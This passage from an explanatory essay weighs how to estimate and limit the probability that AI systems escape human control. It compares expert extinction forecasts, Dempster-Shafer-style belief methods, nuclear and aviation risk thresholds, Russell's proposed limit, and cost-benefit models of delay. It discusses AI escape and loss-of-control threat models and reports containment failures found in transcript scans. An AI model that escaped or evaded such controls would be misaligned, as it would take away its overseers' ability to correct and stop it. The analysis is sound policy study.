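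At the other end, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has called this kind of disaster less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. In an online debate a few years ago, another sceptic put the chance of human extinction at around one in a million per year for the next decade. That is about 1 in 100,000 over ten years, less than a ten-thousandth of Hubinger's figure, even though it covers every cause of extinction. The sceptic argued that a system could take over only if it were far more capable than all its rivals, and that specialised people and AI systems would always be ahead of it in some areas. Other sceptics add that early systems would make clumsy, failed attempts, which would frighten governments into acting before a stronger system came along. Christiano agrees that there have been warnings, but he thinks recent events are roughly what people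 should expect to see "shortly before something really bad" happens.

Almost none of these numbers are estimates of the Compton constant. Most are probabilities of extinction or takeover, and like Carlsmith's and Tegmark's estimates, they apply to civilisation as a whole. A company can't use them to estimate the probability that a model it is about to release will escape.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

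Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They considered three ways to justify such a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents, but there is no suitable set of past events, and people disagree about whether to compare AI with earlier technologies or with the arrival of a more intelligent species. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, which people usually trust when the person has a good track record, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

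A good record on other questions is a poor substitute for a record on this one, partly because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent for events that really have a one in a million chance, and another gives the correct figure. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). When the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster loses 0.0001 points and the second loses practically nothing. Even if the risk really were 1 percent each time, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of 100 independent events happened. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent questions, all without the event happening, to rule out 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

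The evidence from AI forecasts is mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. Three quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about the pace of progress, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether AI systems will act against people or whether anyone could stop them.

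One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a system would halve the risk of a catastrophe 100 times as bad as the delay. The delay is worthwhile if the risk without it is above 2 percent. A government that refuses to delay is then acting as though the risk is below 2 percent, and it would be better to state that estimate and defend it.

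This reply is correct, but it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable. In the example, the sceptics at 0.1 percent would reject the delay and the concerned group at 25 percent would accept it, so the surveys can't settle whether to delay. If a different safeguard had the same benefit at a hundredth of the cost, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.02 percent, and both groups would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. Judging such policies still requires an estimate of the probability, but a rough one is enough.

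The other main reply is that words are worse than numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. More recently, when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. A reader could have taken that to mean 1 percent or 40 percent. His later numbers are rough, but they are specific enough for people to dispute.

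Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the level of these estimates deserves little trust. A median of 5 percent shouldn't determine whether a company may release a model when it might have been far lower if the question had been asked in another format. The estimates are still worth collecting because they show who disagrees with whom, by how much, and under what conditions.

### Beyond a single probability

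Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks much of the trouble comes from asking for a single probability, which mixes up randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't have one, so at most four could, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if you saw them.

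Lohn proposes that each expert divide 100 percent among evidence that an AI catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first share plus ignorance. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe, it makes an enormous difference how much of the remaining 85 and 80 percent is evidence against one and how much is ignorance.

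Suppose first that the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance. Each expert then has some independent evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. The chance that both pieces of evidence are worthless is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, so their combined Belief is 32 percent. The Plausibility is 100 percent because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

If the remaining 85 and 80 percent instead count as evidence against catastrophe, the method again multiplies the experts' shares. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent. The other 29 percent is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's points against it. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Dempster's rule discards the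 conflict and rescales the rest, so both figures become 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent.

So the same two opening statements can produce a Belief of 32 percent or 3 percent. Lohn advises still asking experts for a probability, but also asking them how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show what experts disagree about. For example, the sceptics at 0.1 percent and the concerned group at 25 percent might both have a Belief of 0.05 percent. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they had much better evidence against one.

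The method has its own problems. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most people who study AI risk have read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17 percent in the second case instead of 4.2 percent. The analyst's choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the experts' answers. The brief also converts the shares back into a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. This leads to the absurd result that an expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it has a probability of 100 percent.

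Lohn concedes that the different rules can give strange results, and that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief. Someone also has to decide which number to act on. A regulator who used Plausibility would restrict almost any poorly understood system, while one who used Belief would do very little until there was strong evidence of danger, which might be too late if an escape were irreversible.

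## How low must the probability be before a system is built or released?

An estimate can settle whether to build or release a system only if someone has decided how much risk is too much. A risk threshold is a level of probability or expected harm above which an activity may not proceed. Regulators have spent decades setting such thresholds for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and most proposals for AI borrow from them.

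### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants the chance of core damage at a reactor to stay below about 1 in 10,000 per year. Engels and colleagues quote this figure correctly, but it isn't a legal limit. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the 1986 policy behind it influenced various regulatory actions but was not a regulation. The policy's own objectives concern deaths. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and there is a similar objective for cancer. Core damage is used as a stand-in for these risks because it is easier to calculate.

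Some early proposals used lower numbers for different events. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested that accidents with serious radiation doses should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1980, an advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melting, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The committee thought engineers would struggle to show with very high confidence that melting was much rarer than that, because sabotage or an earthquake could make many things fail at once. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactive material. In effect, it chose a melting limit that someone could check and relied on a further barrier to reduce the overall risk.

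The NRC uses the figure when a company wants to change something at a plant. Under its *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC will consider a change that adds less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year to the chance of core damage. It considers an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and it doesn't normally consider larger increases. These boundaries are "indicative values only", because the NRC thinks calculated risks are too approximate to decide a case by themselves.

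In US aviation, the limit for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. European regulators use the same limit. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, European designers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is.

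The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up a larger limit. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit is divided equally among 100 failure conditions, the assumed number that could cause a fatal accident on a typical large aircraft, which gives one in a billion per hour for each.

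Engels and colleagues give the aviation limit as a fatality rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. That is 10,000 times the FAA's limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, and 100 times its allowance for all of them together. At that rate, a plane flying 3,000 hours a year would have a 3 percent annual chance of a fatal accident, and a fleet of 30,000 such planes would have about 900 fatal accidents a year. The figure is close to the actual rate of fatal accidents among small private planes in the United States, so it may have come from there.

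Aviation's standard also looks stricter than it is because it is stated per flight hour. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, 1 in 10 million per hour comes to about 1 in 3,300 per year, three times the NRC's figure for a reactor.

These are all design targets, which engineers compare with calculated probabilities before any accident happens. Observed accident rates are based on accidents that have happened, and they include causes that the calculations leave out. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights last a little over two hours on average, that is roughly one per 12 million hours from all causes, including weather and pilot error. The overall rate of fatal accidents is therefore about the same as the target for system failures alone.

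Reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, slightly worse than the NRC's target of one per 10,000. (Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima gives one per 4,000.) Even if the true rate met the target exactly, the chance of at least three accidents would be 32 percent, so the record doesn't show that the target was missed. The NRC also had no authority over Chernobyl or Fukushima.

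### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much lower limit for AI. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), he asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". The NRC's figure for core damage is 10,000 times higher, at one in 10,000 per year.

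Journalists have reported Russell's reasoning with different starting points. In Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in 10 million a year and concludes that the acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives the meltdown risk as one in a million. Neither figure matches the NRC's guideline. The starting point affects the acceptable extinction risk he calculates, but not his general argument that extinction is far worse than a meltdown and should be far less likely.

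The two articles also differ on how far AI is from meeting the limit. Whitworth quotes Russell as saying that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while Koch reports a factor of 10 million. Koch's factor compares a 10 percent risk over an unspecified period with an annual limit of one in 100 million. If the 10 percent were spread over a century, the risk would be about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit, which matches the low end of Whitworth's range.

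With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Extinction would kill about 8 million times as many people, so lowering even the loosest of those limits in proportion would give about one in 8 trillion a year. Russell's limit of one in 100 million is lenient by that standard, although not every loss of control would kill everyone.

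Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates the comparison with aviation by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in 10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers could refuse to board those aircraft. Russell's version of the analogy is better here because it puts the whole world on a plane that never lands, so nobody can opt out of the risk.

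### Should the threshold measure risk or capability?

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, which are what people care about, but nobody can estimate these reliably for advanced AI. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to replicate without help, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Capability is easier to test but only loosely related to harm, which also depends on safeguards and on how people use the system.

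One recommendation is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape per year. If a risk model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance once a system can carry out every step of replicating itself, that capability becomes the threshold, and the company must add safeguards that reduce the risk tenfold before going further.

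The capability threshold in this example is no more accurate than the risk model behind it. But staff can run a replication test on the day of a decision, when there may be pressure to release the system, without arguing about the whole model again. A company that sets capability thresholds without any risk model could unknowingly accept a much higher risk of escape than of, say, a cyberattack.

A regulator could also use two risk thresholds instead of one. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In between, many industries require the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives companies a reason to improve after they meet the upper limit, but critics find the rule vague.

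### Sharing a ceiling among 50 systems

A limit on total risk has to be divided before any one company can apply it. The FAA used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A combined limit lets the operator choose where to reduce risk.

Suppose a government wants the chance that any AI system escapes human control to stay below 1 in a million a year, and 50 systems are capable enough to matter. Dividing that limit equally gives each system a limit of 1 in 50 million a year. This works even if the systems have the same weaknesses, because the chance that at least one escapes can't be greater than the sum of their individual chances. If each system carries out 10 million runs a year, its limit per run is 1 in 500 trillion. Dividing Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million the same way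 would give each system a limit of 1 in 5 billion a year.

Someone has to keep track of the total, because a limit per system would not limit the total risk without a cap on the number of systems. If the number of systems grew to 500, each system's share would shrink to 1 in 500 million, and a company that had met the old limit might fail the new one without changing anything.

None of the estimation methods can currently confirm a figure like 1 in 50 million.

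| Method | What it can currently resolve |
|---|---|
| Oversight games | Failure rates of several percent or more, with 50 games per pair of models |
| Fault trees | A product uncertain by a factor of 1,000, if three inputs are each known to within a factor of ten |
| Forecasts from near misses | Up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, often with large errors |
| Incidents | An annual risk of escape anywhere from near zero to near 100 percent |
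| Expert judgement | Answers from about one in a million to 37 percent for extinction |

Even a very large record with no escapes would not show that the probability is low enough. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found four containment failures and no escapes. If every transcript was an independent trial, the rule of three puts the chance of an escape below about 1 in 160 million per transcript. A system that produced 10 million transcripts a year could still have a 6 percent chance of escaping in that year, about three million times its share.

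The limit is even harder to meet because the safety argument itself may be flawed. If one safety argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, the chance of an escape when the argument is flawed would have to be below 1 in 50,000. A developer might defend that figure for a weak system that plainly lacks the skills to escape, or for one inside physical barriers. For a system that might be able to escape, the limit would amount to a ban until someone found a much better way to show that it was safe. Russell would probably accept that, since he thinks the world must be absolutely sure of safety before going ahead.

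A regulator using the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend might still be able to tell a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 1,000. Even that would be useful, since several people inside the industry put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more.

### What developers and the law require

The main developers have relied on capability thresholds. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such thresholds, but didn't appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. They also noted that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so. At the end of 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk, and asked OpenAI for measurable, enforceable thresholds.

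A numerical threshold can have little to do with escape. To address loss of control, xAI's August 2025 framework capped the rate of dishonest answers on a test called MASK at one in two. Anyone can check whether a model meets this limit, but the result doesn't show whether people could stop the model.

Anthropic's risk reports have stated their headline conclusions about overall risk in words rather than numbers. Its first report on sabotage by its own models, in October 2025, called the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR later judged, also in words, that the company's mid-July 2026 models posed a low risk. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a regulator who took "very low" to mean 1 in 100 would stop the release, and one who took it to mean one in a million would allow it.

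The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an estimate. Loss of control is one of four risks that all signatories developing the most capable models must assess. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and define in advance the level of risk they will accept. However, each company chooses its own level, and the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

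Stix and colleagues also list two American measures that address loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53, a law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, but it sets no maximum probability. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of loss of control.

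Proposals became stronger in the autumn of 2026. Representative Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation, certification of containment before a model is released, and criminal penalties for releasing one without it. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

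The effect of such a power depends on what the government has to prove. When the evidence is as weak as it is today, the burden of proof matters more than the exact limit. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, published by Politico in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a model really had a 5 percent chance of escaping in the next year. The government probably couldn't prove this with today's methods, and a court might not consider the danger imminent. Russell's rule would block the same model, because its developer couldn't prove that the risk was below one in 100 million.

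### The dispute over a numerical limit

Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count this as a major advantage, but they acknowledge that a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an unbiased fault tree analysis gives 1 in 300. If analysts halve two uncertain inputs along the route that contributes most of the risk, the estimate falls to about 1 in 1,200 and the system passes, even though it would be hard to prove either input wrong.

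Outside checks would make the estimate harder to skew. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit that society has already set. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that no assessor can easily skew the overall probability. Regulators may also need to make their own estimates, which would require expertise and access that many of them lack.

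A company could also exploit the unit of exposure. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per model, a company that replaced its model every month could reach a total risk of 1.2 percent a year without exceeding the limit. Another loophole would exist if companies had to count only the risk they add to what their competitors already create, because each could then behave recklessly as long as the others did. Koessler and colleagues think that counting only the added risk makes sense for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but rogue AI would be a new danger.

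Supporters of numerical estimates want to use them to compare risks as well as limit them. If a company measures the risks of escape and of biological attack in expected deaths, it can see where safety spending would do the most good. This works only if the estimates have similar biases. The NRC gives the same warning about reactors, because analysts may deliberately overestimate some risks, such as fire, while estimating others more realistically.

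The most serious objection is that an official number could make an unsafe system look safe, as the NASA managers' figure did for the shuttle. People might trust a similar figure from an AI company even more if it came with a certificate. Companies could reduce this danger by publishing the estimate and its assumptions, not just a pass or fail, so that critics could challenge the estimate as Kent challenged the collider bounds.

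Some companies reportedly object that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, an unsigned summary of a question session, says Russell replied that this argument would be poorly received for nuclear power. He is right that a company's ignorance of a risk is a poor reason to let it take that risk. Still, the NRC's advisers avoided a limit that engineers couldn't show they had met, and a government that sets such a limit for AI should expect either that development will halt or that companies will manipulate their calculations to meet it.

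Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible when the estimated risk is low, because an estimate of one in 100 million may mostly reflect what the analysts left out. But a high estimate should be enough to stop a release, even if it is imprecise. If a developer's own analysis gives a 5 percent chance of escape, the true probability could be ten times lower and still exceed every limit discussed here.

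## Is a one-in-a-million chance of escape worth paying to reduce?

A system that meets its risk limit may still carry some risk, which a company or government could pay to reduce further. One way to judge whether that is worth the money is to calculate the expected loss, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be.

Not every escape would kill everyone, but if an escape did, a one-in-a-million chance of escape would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, since about 8 billion people are alive. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the expected loss would be about $80 billion.

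Economists derive the $10 million from what people will pay for slightly more safety, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying values preventing one expected death at $10 million. If 8 billion people each paid $10, the total would be $80 billion. The actual total would be lower because people in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much, and lower still if most escapes killed few people.

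### What a reduction is worth

A safeguard's value depends on how much it reduces the risk of escape, not on how large that risk is. A safeguard that leaves a 10 percent risk unchanged is worth nothing. If a safeguard lowers the chance of escape from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, it saves 800 lives in expectation and is worth up to $8 billion.

In October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) published a version of the expected-loss argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He had agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He argued that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

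If mathematicians cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 to 4.9 percent, they would save about 8 million lives in expectation. If they instead removed a thousandth of a 5 percent risk, they would save about 400,000, and if they removed a thousandth of a one-in-a-million risk, they would save eight. Nobody knows whether they could achieve any of these reductions. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving the 0.1-point cut would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot for a small research institute.

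Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the US government's rules for cost-benefit analysis. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount because the benefit comes later, they calculate that the reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans alone.

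The 0.1 percentage point reduction is a judgement, and the package would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06. On the same assumptions, removing a one-in-a-million risk of such a catastrophe would be worth about $650 million to the United States. The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so that spending couldn't pay for itself if the risk from AI were that small.

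Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a country should spend when each extra dollar buys less safety than the last. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within about a decade. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is 0.1 percent, the best policy is to spend nothing.

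By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent buys about $3 worth of safety when the risk is 1 percent and about 30 cents' worth when it is 0.1 percent. At one in a million, it would buy 0.03 cents' worth. A large national programme therefore makes no sense for a risk that small, but a cheap and effective fix could still be worthwhile. If a $1 million change to a monitoring system halved a one-in-a-million chance of escape, it would save an expected 4,000 lives, at $250 each.

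### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, and some philosophers think this is most of what would be bad about it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that even small reductions in the risk therefore have enormous expected value. In a scenario he calls conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, and removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth 10 billion.

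The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that such sums ignore background risk. Preventing one catastrophe doesn't guarantee a billion more years, because something else could kill everyone later. If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century and *N* people live in each, the expected number of future lives is roughly

N × (1 − r)/r

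At a risk of 20 percent per century, close to what several writers on the subject believe, this is only four times *N*. The table uses Thorstad's figures for Bostrom's scenario.

| Background risk per century | Expected future lives | Future lives saved by removing a one in a million risk |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10 million billion | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 billion | 1 million |
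| 1% | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 4,000 |

In the last row, future generations add only 50% to the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. This is surprising because people who think the world is very dangerous usually make the strongest case for reducing extinction risk. In this calculation, surviving this century is worth less if the coming centuries are more dangerous.

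The reply depends on the risk staying high. If humanity got through a dangerous period and the risk then fell to one in a million per century, the expected number of future lives would be about 10¹⁵, and removing a one-in-a-million risk today would again be worth about a billion lives. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. He also points out that birth rates are falling, and cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. In that case, removing today's one-in-a-million risk would save at most 30,000 future lives in expectation.

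Counting future generations could add modestly to the value of reducing the risk or multiply it by more than a million, depending on conditions thousands of centuries from now. Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis. Counting them in full would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices. Many safety measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting future generations.

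### Should people pay more than the expected loss?

Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires because losing a house is much worse than paying a few hundred dollars many times. Richard Posner, an American judge, applied similar reasoning to disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He treated moderate forms of the precautionary principle as ordinary cost-benefit analysis by people who dislike risk. If a society gave extinction twice its normal weight for this reason, it would pay up to $160 billion, instead of $80 billion, to remove a one-in-a-million chance of it.

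The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed several versions of a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle". Under the weakest, regulators count the full expected loss from a catastrophe even when it is very improbable, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. A stronger version adds knock-on effects such as panic and economic disruption. Under a still stronger version, regulators pay extra for a margin of safety, as homeowners do when buying insurance. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, Sunstein thought it could be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided this didn't cost too much.

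Sunstein was also a prominent critic of stricter precautionary principles, which forbid anything that might do serious harm until someone proves it safe. Such a rule gives no guidance, because it would forbid a company both to release an AI system that might escape and to withhold one that might stop the next pandemic. A premium avoids this problem if regulators apply it to catastrophes on both sides. They would still have to decide how large the premium should be and estimate how many catastrophes AI might prevent.

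### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In the simplest version of his model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10 percent richer but has a 1 percent chance of killing them all.

The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1 percent yearly risk of dying is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. If using the AI raises consumption by 10 percent, the gain is worth that risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all. Life also becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even at a 1 percent risk they should stop once a year of life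 is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on the key parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. Jones (2025) explains in slides from a later talk that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have.

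A second version of the model has a single risk of extinction, when people start using the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unless γ is close to 1, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, which gives people a reason to risk their lives for the chance of an extra century. Giving more weight to the distant future has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 3 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if lives stay the same length, and raises it from 27 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. Part of the increase comes from assuming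 that births continue at the same rate, so longer lives also mean a larger population.

Even the lowest figure in the table is 19,000 times one in a million. If the model is roughly right, a one in a million chance of extinction is no reason to give up a technology with benefits this large. But the figures assume that people must choose between taking the risk now and never having the AI. If they could make the AI safer first, they might do better to wait, as Jones acknowledges. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

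### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligent system might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

Suppose that people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if its arrival doesn't kill them. The 1,400 comes from keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies at once, building it raises life expectancy when

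(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If people had only a 1 percent chance of living the 1,400 years and otherwise lived as long as they do now, the highest acceptable risk would be about 25 percent.

Developers could also wait and make the system safer. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of everyone dying would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and that many people die in a little over an hour. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, more people would die during a two-hour delay to remove that risk than the delay would save. If superintelligence would prevent only 1 in 100 of those deaths, the break-even delay would be nearly five days. Larger risks justify much longer delays. Lowering the risk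 by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die in a year.

In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling fast enough to save more people than die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best wait is about two and a half years, which brings the risk down to 3.4 percent. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, because waiting achieves so little. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reflects more elaborate versions of the model, which often favour a pause of months or a few years once developers have a system they can study but haven't yet deployed.

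He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers, or a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept a later one. Because a delay doesn't guarantee more safety, its benefit depends on how much safety people gain from it.

These calculations count only people who are alive now. By Bostrom's own 2013 figure, removing a one-in-a-million risk would save 10 billion future lives, about as many people as die in 160 years at the present rate. But if the background risk is 20 percent per century, counting future lives would justify only about another half hour of waiting. Someone who rejects the 2026 conclusion for the sake of future generations therefore needs a reason to think that later centuries will be safe.

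A further problem with the 97 percent limit is that the model assigns the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would accept the second. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent". Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, which is a fair reading of a model that leaves out so much. The model's most useful contribution is to quantify the harm of delay, which calculations of the risk alone omit.

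### Does remote catastrophe distract from present harms?

Another objection is that worrying about extinction takes attention from more likely problems. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that the harms AI is more likely to cause are much more mundane. Benthall supports regulating AI, but finds it odd that people who fear an AI-designed virus are alarmed about AI and not about underinvestment in epidemiology. If such a virus is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, and public health institutions would be needed either way.

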